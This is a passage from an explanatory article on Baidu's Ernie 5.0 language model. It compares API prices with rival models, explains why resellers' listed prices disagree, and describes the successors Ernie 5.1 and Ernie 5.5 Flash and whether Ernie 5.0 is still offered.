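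Ernie 5.0 was also expensive by the standards of the Chinese price war that began in May 2024. At the time, ByteDance priced its best Doubao model at ¥0.0008 per thousand tokens, and Baidu responded by making two smaller Ernie models free for businesses (Fortune, 2024). Ernie 4.5 Turbo's input price is the same as that Doubao price. Ernie 5.0's was 7.5 times as high, the same price as Alibaba's Qwen3 Coder in VentureBeat's comparison.

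### Ernie 5.0 and its American rivals in November 2025

Ernie 5.0 was cheaper than every American model in VentureBeat's price table, though VentureBeat called it "mid-range" next to them. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both cost $1.25 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, Grok 4 cost $3 and $15, and Claude Opus 4.1 cost $15 and $75.

That table leaves out Ernie's higher rate, which changes the result for long documents. The costs below use November 2025 prices and an exchange rate of about 7.06 yuan to the dollar.

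| Model | 10,000 in, 2,000 out | 100,000 in, 2,000 out |
|---|---|---|
| Ernie 5.0 | $0.015 | $0.153 |
| Ernie 4.5 Turbo | $0.002 | $0.012 |
| GPT-5.1 | $0.033 | $0.145 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $0.033 | $0.145 |

Ernie 5.0 cost less than half as much as GPT-5.1 or Gemini 2.5 Pro for the shorter request. It cost slightly more than either for the longer one because its input price, ¥10 (about $1.42) per million tokens, was higher than theirs. Its output was still much cheaper, so it cost more overall only when the input was more than roughly 25 times as long as the output, as it can be when summarising long contracts.

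### A comparison with late 2026

By December 2026, Google's main models cost more than Ernie 5.0 had. Google Cloud's prices for the Gemini 4 family ranged from $1.50 and $7.50 per million tokens for Hydrogen to $4 and $20 for Argon and Carbon. Argon and Carbon had cost half as much until 30 November. The shorter request cost 3 cents with Hydrogen and 8 cents with Argon.

Ernie 5.0 would still have been cheap compared with these, at about 1.6 cents by its last known price. But Gemini 4 is a much newer family, so the prices were not for equivalent models. Baidu's own prices had also fallen. Its Ernie 5.5 Flash Preview cost ¥2 and ¥8 per million tokens at busy times, a third of Ernie 5.0's price, according to TMTPost's *百度文心5.5 Flash Preview发布，总参数2800亿，支持100万token上下文*.

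### Why the published dollar prices disagree

Listings give different dollar figures for Baidu's yuan price for short inputs. Most differ because they use different exchange rates or omit one of Baidu's two rates, but some are wrong.

| Listing | Input, per million | Output, per million | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| VentureBeat | $0.85 | $3.40 | ¥6 and ¥24 at about 7.06 yuan to the dollar |
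| ModelCompare | $0.84 | $3.37 | The same at about 7.12 |
| LLM Reference | $0.89 | $3.54 | The same at about 6.78 |
| AnotherWrapper | $1.40 | $5.60 | The long-input rate, ¥10 and ¥40, at 7.14 |
| 302.AI, "official price" for short inputs | $0.86 | $1.43 | ¥6 at 7.00, with an error in the output price |
| 302.AI, own price for short inputs | $0.946 | $1.573 | The line above plus a 10% margin |

302.AI's list gives the wrong output price for short requests. Baidu charged ¥24, which is $3.43 at seven yuan to the dollar, but 302.AI listed $1.43. Someone may have mistyped one digit or copied the input price for long requests, which is also $1.43. Even with its margin included, 302.AI's listed price was less than half of Baidu's, so it either lost money on short requests or billed customers more than it advertised.

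AI/ML API, another reseller, lists the preview at $0.0936 "per input" and $0.3718 "per output" but doesn't say how many tokens each price covers. If the prices are per million tokens, they are about a ninth of Baidu's and probably belong to a different model.

Design for Online lists the preview at $0.000 for both input and output but calls it "among the most expensive on the market". The same page also describes the model as "not priced", so the zeros stand for missing data.

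Developers in China needed only the yuan price. Anyone paying in dollars had to check the bill from the company they bought from, since a reseller's margin could easily be larger than a few per cent of exchange-rate difference.

### Price per token is not cost per task

A model with a low price per token can still be expensive if it produces many tokens. The Ernie 5.0 preview produced 40 million output tokens in Artificial Analysis's index tests, according to Dataconomy. That is nearly five times the median of 8.3 million for reasoning models at a similar price, though Dataconomy calls it "somewhat higher than average".

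At $3.40 per million, those 40 million tokens would have cost about $136. A model that wrote the median number of tokens could have been priced at up to $16 per million for output and still cost less. GPT-5.1's output price was $10 per million, almost three times Ernie's, but its output would have cost less in total if it had needed fewer than about 13.6 million tokens for the same tests.

The same document may also be 10,000 tokens for one model and 12,000 for another, and the second developer will charge for the extra 2,000. This matters especially for Chinese text, because a tokeniser designed mainly for English may need more tokens to represent it.

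Failed requests also add to the cost. If a model solves a problem half the time and the developer repeats each failed request until it works, each solved problem costs, on average, twice as much as one request. Someone must then check the answers, which may well cost more than the tokens.

Artificial Analysis now publishes the average cost of a task in its index, a figure that reflects how much each model writes. It has no such figure for Ernie 5.0 because it lists the preview as having no public API. To estimate what Ernie 5.0 would cost them, developers had to run a sample of their own requests and add up the token counts in the replies.

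## What replaced Ernie 5.0, and is it still offered?

Baidu followed Ernie 5.0 with two cheaper text models, Ernie 5.1 in May 2026 and Ernie 5.5 Flash Preview in November. Unlike Ernie 5.0, neither handles images, sound or video. Ernie 5.0 was apparently still on sale at the end of August. Since then, Baidu doesn't appear to have announced its withdrawal or confirmed that developers can still call it in December.

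### Ernie 5.1, a smaller model taken from Ernie 5.0

A preview of Ernie 5.1 appeared at the end of April 2026. Baidu released the model on 9 May on Qianfan and the Ernie website, according to CnTechPost's *Baidu releases Ernie 5.1*. This was only 15 weeks after the official release of Ernie 5.0.

Baidu says Ernie 5.1 has about a third of Ernie 5.0's total parameters and half of its active ones, or roughly 800 billion total and fewer than 36 billion active. Baidu extracted the model from Ernie 5.0 using elastic training, the method described in Ernie 5.0's technical report. The proportions are close to those of the reduced model tested in that report, so Baidu probably made Ernie 5.1 in much the same way. At one byte per parameter, Ernie 5.1 would fit on 10 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, while Ernie 5.0 would need 30.

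### What the 6% figure leaves out

Baidu also says pre-training Ernie 5.1 cost about 6% of what comparable models require. The figure is low because most of the computation had already gone into Ernie 5.0, as The Decoder's *Baidu's Ernie 5.1 cuts 94 percent of pre-training costs* points out.

By a rough calculation, elastic training cuts the cost of pre-training the two models together by 31%, while the 94% saving applies to Ernie 5.1 alone. Suppose that pre-training a model of Ernie 5.1's size from scratch costs 100 units. Ernie 5.0 uses about twice as many parameters per token, so pre-training it on the same data would cost about 200, and two separate runs would cost 300. With elastic training, Baidu would pay 200 for Ernie 5.0 and 6 for Ernie 5.1, or 206 in total.

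The 6% is still a fair measure of the extra cost to Baidu, which wanted the large model anyway. A company without a large model like Ernie 5.0 couldn't produce a model like Ernie 5.1 at that cost.

The figure also leaves out post-training. Baidu first fine-tuned the model on a broad set of examples, then trained separate specialist models for code, reasoning and agent tasks. A single "student" model then learned from all of them by comparing its answers with theirs. A last round of reinforcement learning focused on open-ended conversation and creative writing because, according to Baidu, learning from specialists tends to make answers too polished and too similar.

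Neither CnTechPost nor The Decoder names the comparable models or gives the cost in money or the number of chip hours used. CnTechPost calls the models industry models "of similar scale", so the comparison is presumably with models of Ernie 5.1's size, not with Ernie 5.0.

### Moving from Ernie 5.0 to Ernie 5.1

For text, switching from Ernie 5.0 to Ernie 5.1 was easy and saved money. The prices come from LLM Reference's catalogue pages *ERNIE 5.0 on Baidu Qianfan* and *ERNIE 5.1 on Baidu Qianfan* (2026).

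| | Ernie 5.0 | Ernie 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Model name | ernie-5.0 | ernie-5.1 |
| Input, per million tokens | $0.89 | $0.59 |
| Output, per million tokens | $3.54 | $2.65 |
| Context window | 128K | 128K |
| Maximum output | 65,536 tokens | 65,536 tokens |
| Input through the API | Text, images, video | Text |
| LMArena text score | 1,460 (8th, January) | 1,476 (13th, May, preview version) |

At the exchange rate implied by LLM Reference's other prices, Ernie 5.1 cost ¥4 per million input tokens and ¥18 per million output tokens. A request with 10,000 tokens of input and 2,000 of output cost ¥0.076, about 30% less than the ¥0.108 for Ernie 5.0. The saving on long documents is less certain because LLM Reference lists only one pair of prices for each model. It omitted Ernie 5.0's higher rate for long inputs and may have omitted a similar rate for Ernie 5.1.

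Ernie 5.1 Preview scored 16 points higher than ERNIE-5.0-0110, which would mean voters preferred its answers about 52% of the time. But the scores were recorded four months apart, and The Decoder gives only the preview's text score. As in January, Ernie's rank fell even though its score rose. The leader in May, Claude Opus 4.7 with thinking, had 1,503 points.

Ernie 5.1 did better in LMArena's ranking for answers that use web search, where it came fourth with 1,223 points and first among Chinese models. Baidu emphasised this ranking at the launch, but the launch reports include no search score for Ernie 5.0, so the ranking is little help in judging whether Ernie 5.1 was better.

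The loss of image and video input was the main reason not to switch. LLM Reference's *ERNIE 5 Models by Baidu AI* lists Ernie 5.1 as having no vision or multimodal abilities. The same table lists it as lacking reasoning, which is hard to believe because the model scored 99.6 on the 2026 AIME mathematics contest using tools, so the table isn't fully reliable. It is probably right about vision, because The Decoder also describes Ernie 5.1 as a language model and mentions images, audio and video only for Ernie 5.0.

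### Ernie 5.5 Flash

Baidu released Ernie 5.5 Flash in stages. On 5 November 2026 it published the weights of Flash Base, a model that has only been pre-trained, meant for developers who want to do the rest of the training themselves.

Flash Preview, the post-trained version, is the one that could replace Ernie 5.0 in an existing program. Baidu opened it on Qianfan on 11 November, according to TechNode's *Baidu opens API access to ERNIE 5.5 Flash Preview* (2026), and presented it at Baidu World the next day. Baidu released the weights on 24 November, according to 爱范儿's *百度正式开源文心 5.5 Flash Preview* (2026), a day earlier than it had promised.

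Baidu pre-trained Flash from scratch, rather than cutting down Ernie 5.0 as it did for Ernie 5.1. Flash is far smaller than Ernie 5.0, with 280 billion parameters in total and 14 billion active. Baidu also disclosed more about the design than it had for Ernie 5.0. It said that Flash has 43 layers and that nearly every layer has 512 experts. Each token uses ten of these, plus one expert that all tokens share.

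Flash accepts up to a million tokens, about eight times as many as Ernie 5.0. A conventional model stores information about every earlier token in every layer, so a long document uses a lot of memory. In Flash, only one layer in seven does this. The others compress each run of 128 tokens into one entry and keep only the most recent tokens in full, so a million tokens take up about 7,800 entries in each of those layers. But Baidu pre-trained the model on sequences of at most 128K tokens, so its performance on longer documents is worth testing.

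At busy times, Flash Preview costs ¥2 per million input tokens and ¥8 per million output tokens. Both prices halve at quiet times. Baidu launched the model with a further temporary 50% discount, according to *实测百度文心5.5 Flash Preview*, a hands-on test on TMTPost's Chinese site (钛媒体). At the full busy-time price, the request that cost ¥0.108 with Ernie 5.0 costs ¥0.036. With 100,000 tokens of input, it costs about ¥0.22 instead of ¥1.08, if Baidu doesn't charge extra for long inputs.

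It is less clear whether the answers are better than Ernie 5.0's. Flash Preview scored 1,668 in an LMArena ranking for building web pages, second among open models and fourth among Chinese ones. That is a good result for its size, but the text ranking uses a different scale. 钛媒体's reviewer praised the model's speed and visual design. The model built an interactive personality quiz in 137 seconds, using about 46,000 tokens. But the reviewer chose the tasks, and none directly compared the model with Ernie 5.0.

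"Flash" usually means a fast, cheap model, and Baidu hasn't released a larger Ernie 5.5. TechNode's *Baidu says ERNIE will return to AI's top tier* (2026) reported that Baidu's managers had said in August that Ernie "will return" to the top tier of AI. Seven months after presenting Ernie 5.0 as a match for the best American models, Baidu was in effect admitting that Ernie had dropped out of that tier.

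Developers who switch will again be using a preview. Sun Tianxiang, who heads Baidu's foundation-model research, said at Baidu World that the name was rather long and that his team was working to remove the word "Preview" soon.

### What happened to images, sound and video?

Baidu has spread these abilities over several products. In April 2026 it released ERNIE-Image, an open-weight model for making pictures that has 8 billion parameters and runs on a good consumer graphics card. Baidu's Hugging Face page also has the Qianfan-VL models and a collection called Unlimited-OCR, both for reading pictures.

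Baidu's digital-presenter service, Yijing (一镜), uses an in-house video model and can take a short drama from idea to finished film. Making the video costs as little as ¥0.2 a second, or ¥12 a minute, according to Xinhua's *李彦宏首提“组织进化三原则”，判断AI下一幕是智能组织* (2026).

On 12 November Baidu also announced two "application models", both available to companies through Qianfan. One is a fast reasoning model, and the other generates "micro-expressions", presumably for the faces of Yijing's presenters. Neither is a general successor to Ernie 5.0.

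Flash Preview handles only text, so users can't show it a photograph, but it can produce pictures indirectly by writing code. In one of Baidu's demonstrations, it used the 3D program Blender to lay out scenes and camera moves, and a separate video model then rendered the footage. 钛媒体's reviewer had it make a 15-second film about the history of Western art entirely in code, which took 40 minutes.

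The loss hurts developers less than it weakens Baidu's case for its design. Ernie 5.0's API very probably returned only text, so developers lose only image and video input, which they can partly replace by having a vision model describe the material to Ernie 5.1 or Flash. But joining separate models is close to what Baidu criticised in January, when it presented one network for all media as the better approach. Baidu's later releases suggest that customers wanted cheap text and code more urgently, though they don't show that the single-network approach failed.

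Audio is the biggest gap. Baidu doesn't seem to have released a replacement for Ernie 5.0's ability to understand sound, though few developers could have used that ability, since the API apparently didn't accept audio.

### Baidu's turn towards open weights

Flash Preview, the more finished of the two Flash models, has the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use, change and redistribute the model, including in commercial products. Flash Base has separate terms, according to TechNode's *Baidu opens ERNIE 5.5 Flash Preview weights with million-token context* (2026). The software directory TrustList identifies these as Baidu's own "Model License Agreement v1.0", which a company would have to read before building on Flash Base.

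Either model is much easier to run privately than Ernie 5.0 would have been. At one byte per parameter, the weights take 280 gigabytes and just fit on four 80-gigabyte chips.

ChinaTechNews' *In Strategic Reversal, Baidu Open-Sources 280-Billion Parameter ERNIE 5.5 AI Model* (2026) contrasts the release with the earlier views of Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li. It reports that Li repeatedly called open-source AI a "wealth trap" and maintained that closed models were the only viable way to make money. The article doesn't say when or where he used the phrase, which may be a loose translation.

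Baidu has gone back and forth on opening its models, so "reversal" is too strong a word. It opened Ernie 4.5 in June 2025, kept Ernie 5.0 and Ernie 5.1 closed, and then opened Ernie 5.5 Flash. Model size explains this pattern better than a change of mind. The largest open Ernie model, from the 4.5 family, has 424 billion parameters, while the closed ones have about 800 billion and 2.4 trillion. The models Baidu has opened are ones that rivals such as DeepSeek already match with free models.

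According to the Chinese newspaper National Business Daily, Li said on 12 November that Baidu would keep investing in more advanced foundation models and adapt models to particular applications. Opening the weights of a large Ernie 5.5 or its successor would be better evidence of a real change in policy.

### Can developers still call Ernie 5.0?

Ernie 5.0 is probably still offered, but Baidu has not confirmed this for December 2026. Baidu does not seem to have published any notice that withdraws the model, sets a date for withdrawing it, or tells customers to move to another one.

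The best recent evidence that Ernie 5.0 is still offered is a third-party price tracker that still listed a price for it on 30 August, citing Baidu's international price page. In November, Baidu also listed Ernie 5.0 in the "Models" menu of its Ernie research site, next to Ernie 5.5 Flash Base, 5.1 and 4.5. The menu entry is weaker evidence because it links to an article about the model, not to a page where developers can use it.

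| Name | Latest evidence | Likely position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ernie-5.0 | Ernie 5.0 still had a listed price on 30 August | Probably available |
| ernie-5.0-thinking-preview | Conflicting listings in July and August | Probably withdrawn or redirected |
| ernie-5.0-thinking-latest | On Qianfan in November 2025 | Unknown |

The reseller 302.AI still listed the preview model, ernie-5.0-thinking-preview, in July, but Artificial Analysis found no company offering it in August. Baidu may have switched it off in between, but it is at least as likely that 302.AI left an entry from November 2025 on its site.

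A reseller may also supply a different model from the one it advertises. Xinhua reported that Baidu launched a marketplace at Baidu World called 词元所 ("token exchange"), which checks for this by comparing the "fingerprints" of suppliers' models and testing their abilities. It isn't known whether Ernie 5.0 is sold there.

Developers with a Qianfan account can test each model name by sending a one-word request. A withdrawn name should produce an error. If Baidu has redirected the name to another model, the model ID in the reply may reveal it.
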